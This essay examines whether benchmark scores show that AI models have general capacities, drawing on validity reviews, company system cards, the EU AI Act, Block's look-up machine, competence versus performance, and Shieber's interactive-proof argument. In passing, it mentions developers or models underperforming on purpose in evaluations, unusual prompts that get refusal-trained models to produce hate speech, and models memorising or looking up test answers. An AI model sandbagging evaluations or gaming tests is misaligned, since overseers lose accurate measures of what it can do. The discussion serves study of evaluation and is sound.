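# Does benchmark success show that an AI model has the capacity a task requires?

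## How a benchmark score becomes a claim about ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare AI models. A tester gives every item to a model, checks each output against the scoring rule and reports the percentage that passed as the score. The score records only how the model did on those items on the day of the test. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators take them as a measure of what the model can do more generally.

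Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reprints one that asks whether, according to Hume, morality ultimately rests on reason, God's commands, social agreements or sympathy. A model gets a point for picking sympathy, which it would do one time in four by guessing at random.

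People run benchmarks such as MMLU to learn about abilities broader than answering the particular questions in the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a benchmark's designers must connect to support a claim about such an ability: a phenomenon they care about, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly.

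### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 philosophy questions correctly, including the Hume question. The weakest conclusion we can draw is *output match*, meaning that the model's outputs were right on those 90 items. This conclusion covers only what happened on the test.

A stronger claim is that the model would also correctly answer about 90% of other four-option philosophy questions of the same kind. This claim is about the *test distribution*, the population of cases from which the authors drew, or could have drawn, their items.

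The strongest claim is that the model has a *capacity*. It would then succeed across the range of cases the task covers, tested or not, given suitable conditions. For moral philosophy the range takes in a great deal that no multiple-choice question touches. A student who understands Hume can explain why he denied that reason alone moves people to act, recognise the view in an unfamiliar passage, and keep hold of it through an hour of objections. Each of these is a *continuation*, meaning any further case after the tested ones: a new item, a follow-up question, a longer version of the task. Anyone who credits the model with the capacity is predicting success on continuations of every relevant kind. (Success does not have to mean perfection, since competent people slip too.)

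In ordinary speech, "the model can do moral philosophy" might mean any of these claims, and an author with evidence for the weakest can easily end up asserting the strongest.

### What a random sample supports

The step from output match to the test distribution has a good justification, which statisticians know from opinion polling. Performance on a random sample predicts performance on the population that the sample came from, provided the developers held the sample out of training. This is the held-out principle. Write p(x) for the probability that the source yields item x, and t(x) for the model's result on it, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The model's accuracy over the whole population is

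A = Σ p(x) t(x),

where the sum runs over every item the source could yield. Nobody can check them all. But if a tester draws n items independently, each result equals 1 with probability A, so the score has an expected value of A and a standard deviation of √(A(1 − A)/n). For a model with a true accuracy of 80% and a test of 1,000 items, that standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, and the score will land within 2.5 points of the truth about 95 times in 100. With only 100 items the margin widens to 8 points.

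The argument doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its outputs, so the principle holds even when nobody understands how the model works. This makes the principle very useful but also limits what it can show. A is an average, weighted by p. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the population, a model that fails every question of that kind loses one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error on a test of 1,000 items. If the source never yields a kind of question, that kind has zero weight, and a model could fail all such questions without changing A.

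Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants take without calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on a sample of AIME problems is therefore good evidence about further AIME problems, but much weaker evidence about the same problems with large, awkward numbers. Mathematical reasoning, as most people understand it, covers both. Inferring the capacity from the score requires a further premise that sampling theory does not supply, for instance that whatever procedure gives the model its right answers on the easy numbers would also work on the awkward ones. Vafa and colleagues similarly point out that standard evaluation relies on the assumption that the cases a model meets in use will resemble the benchmark, and that it can mislead when they do not.

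Even the claim about the test distribution holds only if the items were drawn at random and kept out of the training data. In a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were readily available. For many benchmarks, then, the population is somewhat hypothetical, something like the other questions their creators might have written.

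The requirement about training fails when a model's training data contains test items or their answers, a problem called *contamination*. A program that had stored a benchmark's answers would score 100% on it, but that score would not predict its performance on new items. Contamination can happen without cheating, because models train on enormous amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate. *System Card* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's report of test results for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a possible case. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level problems that its maintainers extracted from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026. The model's knowledge also runs to June 2026. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and wrote that it could not rule out some contamination.

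A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It then had another model read the transcripts for signs of a looked-up answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Even without leaked answers, a field that spends years keeping the methods that raise one score and dropping the rest ends up with methods suited to that particular test. Bean and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

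### Scores in announcements and in law

Model announcements routinely put claims about capability next to benchmark scores. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's capabilities exceeded those of any model it had made generally available, and the next sentence reported the best results to date on "nearly all tested benchmarks". OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the company's new model the most intelligent in the world. It cited scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, along with the model's help in solving open mathematical problems.

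The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the task is to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The model might already have been exposed to those vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A new version like this helps to show that a high score isn't limited to the original items, but it still consists of the same kind of task.

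In its system card, Anthropic opens the chapter on capabilities by stating that Fable 5.1 "is more capable than Fable 5", above a table of scores. Most of the scores support this, some by a wide margin. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research, the score rose from 24.7% to 52.6%. A few scores fell, including the one on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, which went from 63.3% to 62.1%. "More capable" therefore summarises results from different kinds of tests. Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single number, using a variant of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, with 95% intervals that overlap for most of their length. Whether one such number can represent general ability depends on how scores on different benchmarks correlate, which is an empirical question.

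Anthropic relies less on scores when the stakes are high. To assess the risk that a model might help someone make biological weapons, it uses automated tests, which it calls "necessary but not sufficient", along with reports from experts and non-experts who probed the model directly. To assess the risk that AI might take over AI research, it relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. It uses scores in that second assessment mainly as evidence that a model lacks a capacity. For example, Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which the model diagnoses real past faults in the company's systems. Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

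Inferring that a model lacks a capacity from a low score is safer than inferring that it has the capacity from a high one. If a model with the capacity would score high, then a low score counts against its having the capacity, while a high score could have another explanation. But a low score can also mislead. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, hidden checks often fit only one reference solution. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had failed some items with programs that were as good as the reference or more rigorous, so those failures did not show that it lacked the ability.

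Model announcements may be moving away from opening with benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) opens instead with finished work, including a formal, computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours to produce.

The EU's AI Act makes benchmarks part of a legal test. It places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the methods for evaluating these include "indicators and benchmarks". Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model by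 its own decision and supplement the benchmarks as the technology changes.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which covers part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It says that benchmarks for assessing them should be "strong predictors of generality", so lawmakers wanted benchmarks to support something close to the capacity claim. But it also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market and in use.

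Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to apply the legal test. A regulator would take several existing benchmarks of general ability, including a harder version of MMLU and a set of programming problems, and combine the scores into a weighted total. The weights would come from principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. A model would count as high-impact if its total passed a threshold tied to a reference model. The proposal also includes an update every six months and measures against companies that underperform on purpose. This seems a workable way to sort models into more and less advanced. But ranking models doesn't certify what any one of them can do, and the recital's references to generality suggest that lawmakers wanted some certification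 of that kind.

### How people generalise from one answer

Most people never read a system card. They form an impression of a model by asking it a few questions. Vafa and colleagues studied this habit with a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Respondents first read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The team gathered 18,972 of these judgements, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks across MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that its makers designed to be difficult for language models.

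For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to identify pairs likely to change people's minds, and showed respondents more and more of those pairs over seven rounds. Because of this selection, the data are more useful for studying how people generalise than for estimating how often they do. The revisions were regular enough to predict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would change a belief, while a predictor given only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to a mistake than to a success.

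Some of people's expectations were wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the Hume question correctly, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it could also identify which of two short scenes involved something clearly immoral. One scene described a stabbing, and the other described a parent taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. The model answered incorrectly. In another pair of questions, it correctly worked out who was playing where after members of a football team swapped positions, but failed an almost identical puzzle with different starting positions.

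Mistaken expectations matter because people rely on them when deciding what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One can do arithmetic and nothing else. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination no mathematics student would show. The calculus model does at least as well as the arithmetic model on any fixed set of questions. But a user who has watched it solve multivariable problems will probably give it single-variable ones too. If that user splits the work evenly among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong. The user of the arithmetic model, who gives it only arithmetic, will see no errors.

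To test whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared the results of eight models with what people would expect, using BERT's predictions of those expectations instead of new human judgements. For a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user who wants 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca, one of the smallest, came first at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But the reversal is weak evidence about models in 2026, because the gap for cautious users is tiny, the human expectations are estimates, and all eight models are long out of date. The evidence that people's inferences follow regular patterns is much stronger.

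A small follow-up offers some evidence about where the habit might come from. The team asked people to predict the later answers of humans and language models to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, without telling them whether a human or a model was answering. Their confident predictions were correct more often for the humans. This fits the simple idea that people judge models by rules of thumb they learned from other people. For example, a person who can explain Hume can be relied on to recognise that a stabbing is wrong. Such rules might work equally well for some models, but their success with humans is no evidence that they do.

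### What practitioners and benchmark authors do

People who choose between models at work appear to be more careful. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used scores to compare one model with another. That was often enough in academic research, where one team leader said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. It was rarely enough in product and policy work. A low score could stop a model (one engineer spoke of a "hammer blow" to a project), but a high score was not enough to get it released. A policy researcher said his work required "absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities", and a software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision based on a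 benchmark.

The interviewees felt that the tests lacked a connection to the job. A doctoral student who worked on medical models had found that multiple-choice results did not predict performance in the clinic well. Speech recognition was the exception, because its usual metric counts the words a system gets wrong. That is very nearly what users care about, so the score needs little interpretation. Nineteen people, some recruited through other participants, cannot represent a whole industry. Their answers also show only which scores they trusted, and a score they distrusted might still have predicted real performance well.

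People who create benchmarks are in the best position to argue that a score shows ability, and about half of them offer some argument. Bean and colleagues began their November 2025 review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that were plainly off the subject, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

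Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten stated a definition that most experts would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measured the intended phenomenon. Fewer than a third compared the test with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. Many (42.6%) took at least some items from existing benchmarks, though the paper elsewhere gives 38.2% for reuse of earlier benchmarks and human exams together, which is hard to reconcile with the larger figure. Reused items keep the old test's weaknesses and have had more time to end up in training data.

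These figures rest on expert judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some in the 2026 announcements. Still, the main result is clear enough that authors often claim a score measures an ability without defending the claim.

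A benchmark can measure an ability well even if its paper never mentions validity, and a long discussion of validity doesn't guarantee that it will. Bean and colleagues, for example, find that GSM8K has no analysis of the errors models make and no reserve of unpublished items, and they think contamination has probably raised scores over the years. They still judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. Their reservation is about readers who treat scores on these math problems as evidence of logical reasoning.

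## Right outputs and the capacity to produce them: the philosophical argument

If a benchmark contained every question anyone could put to a system, a perfect score would leave nothing to infer about new questions. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even this would not show that the system is intelligent, by which he meant that it has thought or reason at all. He was arguing against behaviourism, the view that to have a mental property is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. Before attacking the behaviourist definition of intelligence, he improved it twice, so that it defined intelligence as something very like a capacity rather than as a test result.

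### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block started from the test in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't. If we define intelligence as passing this test, the test can't be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

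Block therefore considered defining intelligence as a *disposition* to pass the test. A disposition can exist without being tested, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Under this definition, a single pass or failure doesn't settle whether something is intelligent, because either could be an accident. But the definition still relies on the judge, and judges are easy to fool. A 200-line program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would find "father" and reply with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

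So Block dropped the judge and granted the behaviourist, for the sake of argument, a definition of a "sensible" reply. Intelligence would then be the disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". That phrase covers everything a questioner might have typed as well as what the questioner did type, which in benchmark terms means all the continuations.

His other change was to replace "disposition" with "capacity". A paralysed person has no disposition to answer but may be as intelligent as ever. The same goes for a machine whose programmers have made it believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. Block gave a rough formula for each notion. A disposition is a list, perhaps an infinite one, of conditionals that link inputs to outputs:

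If input i₁ occurs, the system emits output o₁.
If input i₂ occurs, the system emits output o₂, and so on.

The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states:

If the system is in state s₁ and receives input i₁, it emits o₁. If it is in state s₂ and receives i₂, it emits o₂, and so on.

In people, the states include suitable beliefs and desires and working input and output organs, while in a machine they might only be intact fuses. A benchmark run checks some lines of the first list. If an output is wrong, the line for that input is false, but the matching line in the second list may still be true, because the system may not have been in the right state.

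Block described these formulas as a first attempt. Someone who says that a friend can swim hardly commits herself to an infinite list of exact conditions, but leaving the conditions completely open would be worse. Jimmy Carter could have borne a child if surgeons had given him a womb, but he did not have the capacity to bear children. The formulas don't specify how to distinguish the capacities a thing has from those it might have had after enough changes.

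### The machine that stores every conversation

Block then described a machine that meets the improved definition and, he argued, has no intelligence. A person can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer, and records the list on tape. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour, and a longer tape would cover a longer test.

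The machine replies sensibly to whatever the questioner types, so it has the capacity that the definition requires, but it only looks up its replies. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence on display is the programmers'. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies. The radio has no capacity of its own, because a person at the other end hears the questions and thinks up the answers. The machine's programmers, by contrast, finished their work before the conversation began. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

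Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched such a machine in 1956, in a passage that the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper. Their machine could in principle pass the test by looking up each response in a "dictionary" that covers every possible input, including the conversation so far. Block extended the argument from passing a test to having a disposition, and then to having a capacity, so a behaviourist can't object that the machine has merely passed a test.

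Block's argument is easy to misapply to benchmarks, because his machine does not fail on new cases, since its tape holds a reply for every one. If having a capacity means succeeding across the range of cases a task covers, the machine has the capacity for an hour's conversation. Block agreed with this but held that the machine does not think. So even suitable outputs in every possible continuation would not show how a system produces them. Many users of AI models want correct answers and may not care how they are produced.

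No real computer could hold Block's table, but a model can easily hold the answers to one benchmark. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset used to test causal reasoning. In such a case, how the model produces its outputs matters in practice, unlike in Block's example, because it determines whether the next output will be right.

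### Replies to Block

One objection is that the machine is far too big to build. Block himself took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2014) calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would have about 10^22278 nodes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could possibly have that capacity without being intelligent.

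Copeland answers that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. Turing called success in his game a criterion for thinking, and elsewhere said he did not aim to define it. He needed only the claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, so a machine that can't exist in the actual world is no counterexample. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber bases a fuller answer to Block on limits of size. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ruling out the giant table does not rule out every other way of simulating intelligence without having it.

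Block had already suggested a hybrid of a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would make mistakes, but so do people, who get bored and misread questions. The hybrid is more relevant to benchmarks than the perfect machine. A model could certainly remember some items and use shortcuts on others, and it might get a respectable score. Shortcuts here are rules that give right answers on the test but aren't the rules the task calls for.

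In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He argued that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and that as far as psychology is concerned "there may be chaos inside". His argument requires some fault in the machine's conversation, and Block had considered two possible faults. The first is that the machine would have no information about events after its programmers finished. Block answered that a castaway who has missed the last 25 years can still be intelligent. The castaway can catch up by talking to people, but the tape also holds sensible replies to anyone who types in the news. The second is that the conversations on the tape end. Block replied that people have a limit too, since no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The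 limit on length is harder to dismiss, because people and the machine seem to reach their limits for different reasons.

Block thought that a system could be intelligent without working as humans do. He imagined Martians who behave just as we do, but whose minds psychologists find to work quite differently. One species might reason directly with sentences of its language, for example, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thought that denying the Martians intelligence on this ground would be "crude human chauvinism". He claimed only that at least one kind of process, simple look-up in an enormous memory, cannot amount to intelligence, and he admitted that he could say little about the "richness" that a look-up machine lacks. His argument therefore covers one extreme case but is not much help with a real model, which may both store and compute a great deal.

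### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, even though boredom, limited memory and death prevent them from fully exercising it. By the same reasoning, a person could in principle keep up a conversation forever, while Block's machine could not. Block accepted this, but he pointed out that anyone who sets those limits aside has to talk about separate mental mechanisms, such as memory and language processing, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do.

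Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying knowledge, from *performance*, the observable behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Since it is debatable whether language models know anything, they define both terms without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. They complain that people who study language models nearly always remember that success does not prove competence but forget that failure does not prove a lack of it.

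They describe several ways a competent model can fail a test. One is that the test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank (2024) studied whether models are sensitive to subject-verb agreement. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better on the probability comparison, which tests whether they track agreement without also requiring them to judge grammar.

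A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, repeats an internal processing step before it answers. In one item, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but "glow sticks" after more. Only the number of repetitions had changed, so the early error did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem. Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another, for instance when memorised answers disrupt a general method the model has also learned.

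But such explanations can excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models did at least as well as the average person on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and when performance fell, they concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. On their criterion, a demand is external to the competence if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. This criterion seems right in principle, but testers rarely know enough about a model's parts to apply it. It would be fairer to ask anyone who blames a failure on an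 obstacle to remove the obstacle and show that performance recovers, as it did when Huginn-0125 ran for longer.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's errors as slips of performance while counting a model's errors against its competence. Cameron Buckner calls the underlying habit "anthropofabulation", measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Treating people and models alike need not favour the models, though. If people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, then human errors should count against human competence too.

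Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model can't be competent if it does a task differently from humans. They argue that a model with an unfamiliar but general method would be competent at addition, while a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not, because it could not do sums missing from the table. Their criticism of chauvinism is close to Block's point about the Martians.

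### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin set out to define capability in a way that model evaluators could use. They imagine a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so to have the ability he must be right reliably. A mistake in a badly lit room should not count against him. A long run of correct verdicts is no evidence of the ability if he has already seen all these vases with their labels, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. A model can also give correct answers without having the ability being tested. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be correct but the model will not have added anything.

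Their definition adapts the old philosophical idea that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt and the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. "Trying" is meant in a minimal sense, so a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

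To find out whether a model is adding 23 and 34, a tester changes the input. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first check. The tester repeats the checks over many questions and several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail, and counts successes among the rest.

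This account makes sense of models that refuse requests. Developers use human ratings to train models not to write hate speech, but unusual prompts can still get some of them to do it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, and leaves the capability in place. But they note that if the training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, most people would say the ability had gone, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To handle such cases, they suggest the definition could also require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model.

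Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the checks have limits. For some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may be relevant. A model that tries on only a few questions could get those few right, so they advise caution when a tester has discarded many outputs. No behavioural check can distinguish between processes that give the same outputs under all conditions, so Block's machine would pass. Harding and Sharadin would probably accept that it can converse, since they write that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Block bases his conclusion that the machine does not think on how it works inside, which these checks do not examine.

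### A model that succeeds only after a change of prompt

A language model can do badly on sentences with one clause nested inside another, yet do well on them when it first sees a few worked examples. It might, for instance, have to choose between "is" and "are" to continue "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models on nested sentences. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had seen.

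Under Block's formula, the model has the capacity if the examples in the prompt put it into a suitable internal state rather than forming part of the input. Prompting differs from Carter's surgery because it does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Further training does change them, so Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new one. But Block's formula does not limit how much help a state can provide, so a model might also count as having the capacity when its prompt contains the answers.

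Millière and Rathkopf would say that the model already had the competence, but that without examples it also had to work out what the task was. This is correct only if the examples clarified the task without teaching the model the grammar or giving it a shortcut. A handful of examples could hardly teach English grammar, but if the right verb were plural in all of them, the model could learn to pick the plural every time. A tester should therefore mix singular and plural examples.

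Harding and Sharadin's explanation is that examples can get a model to try, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely when the model is already trying. A tester can check their explanation of examples by changing "keys" to "key", which should change the verb, and "cabinets" to "cabinet", which should not. If the prompt merely gave away the answer, the model would fail the first check. Because it can be tested this way, their account is the most useful of the three here. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. If a product only sends the model sentences without examples, the model lacks the ability in that product, even if it has it elsewhere.

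Some recent definitions of capability from machine learning don't refer to trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given problem within a limit on computation. If the probability is practically zero, the problem is out of reach, and if it is above a chosen threshold, the model has the capability. The threshold excludes lucky guesses but not memorised answers, which can be very reliable. For the nested sentences, this definition gives two results, one with the examples and one without, unless someone first decides that both versions count as the same problem.

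*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over "slices", groups of items with similar conditions. It treats one failed item as weak evidence, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers. The sentences with and without examples could form two slices, and the model would be strong on one and weak on the other. That description is enough to decide what training data the model needs, which is the paper's purpose. But it gives little basis for predicting how the model will perform with a third kind of prompt, and crediting the model with a capacity implies such a prediction.

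Users of AI agents often don't write the full prompt themselves. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the code around the model that constructs prompts, calls tools and processes answers. If the harness always adds the worked examples, the agent can handle nested sentences even though the model alone usually fails. Harding and Sharadin propose treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. By that convention, a model's score in one harness is evidence about the model and harness together, and weaker evidence about the same model in a different harness.

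## What a finite set of test items can prove

A test has a finite number of items, but a capacity covers cases that nobody will ever try. Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a complete table of conversations, suggests that even unlimited testing would not settle whether a system has the capacity. However, Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a fairly short test can give overwhelming evidence of a general capacity to converse, and can also rule out a machine like Block's. Both of his conclusions depend heavily on how the tester chooses the questions.

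### From a sample to a capacity

Shieber borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. A *verifier* puts random questions to a *prover* and accepts the prover's claim if the answers hold up, with a small, known chance of error. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shows the prover a copy with the order of its points scrambled, and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, the prover can work out the answer. If they are the same, the copy contains no clue and the prover has to guess. A prover with a false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and k rounds with probability 1/2^k, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

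Shieber offered this as an analogy for the Turing test, without claiming that the test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense. Like the held-out principle, his reasoning about chance relies on random sampling, but he used it to work out how likely a weak system is to pass.

He counted a system as having a general capacity if it gets more than half of all possible cases right, tested or not. He set the pass mark for the test higher, at three quarters. Let c be the share of all cases that a capable system must exceed, and let s be the pass mark. A system that falls short gets at least a share 1 − c of all cases wrong, so on k random items it will on average make at least μ = (1 − c)k mistakes. To score above s, it must make fewer than (1 − s)k, which is below μ by the fraction δ = (s − c)/(1 − c). By a standard result called the Chernoff bound, a count of independent random events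 comes out that far below its average with a probability of less than exp(−μδ²/2). Putting in the values of μ and δ gives

probability of passing < exp(−k(s − c)² / (2(1 − c))).

With c = 1/2 and s = 3/4, the right-hand side is exp(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 items, 1 in 140 million for 300 items and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000 items. Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 items, which doesn't match the formula, but the error is harmless because the bound is very loose. A tighter version puts the chance for 300 items below 1 in 10^17. For 100 items, a system that is right on exactly half of all cases behaves like a fair coin, which comes up heads more than 75 times in 100 only about once in 11 million attempts.

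The formula gives the chance that a weak system passes. Shieber also concluded that a system which has passed is almost certainly not weak. That conclusion requires an assumption about how many weak systems take the test. If a developer tries 500 weak versions of a program on the same 100 items and reports the best result, one of them could pass under the formula. Adding items quickly offsets this, because the chance of a false pass shrinks exponentially with the number of items.

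### Why a complete table does not fit in the universe

Block's machine does have a general capacity in this sense, so the bound alone can't rule it out. Shieber's second argument concerns storage. A program needs very little memory to hold the answers to a fixed list of questions. But if random sampling shows that a look-up system can handle at least half of all possible conversations, its table must contain every conversation it can handle. English text carries about one bit per character, so the number of plausible conversations roughly doubles with each added character.

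To find out when the table becomes impossible, Shieber estimated how much information the universe could hold. He divided space into cells about 10^−35 metres across, the scale below which storing information would create a black hole, and assumed that each cell could hold one bit. This gave less than 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. That is roughly 2^670, so a table covering all conversations of about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of talk, would not fit. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a table covering all conversations of about 4,000 characters would not fit.

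*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) recalculates the limit as about 37 seconds of speech. The limit drops to about 27 seconds if the machine can retrieve replies from distant parts of its memory no faster than light, and to about 18 seconds if storage capacity depends on a region's surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would reach its limit in under six seconds.

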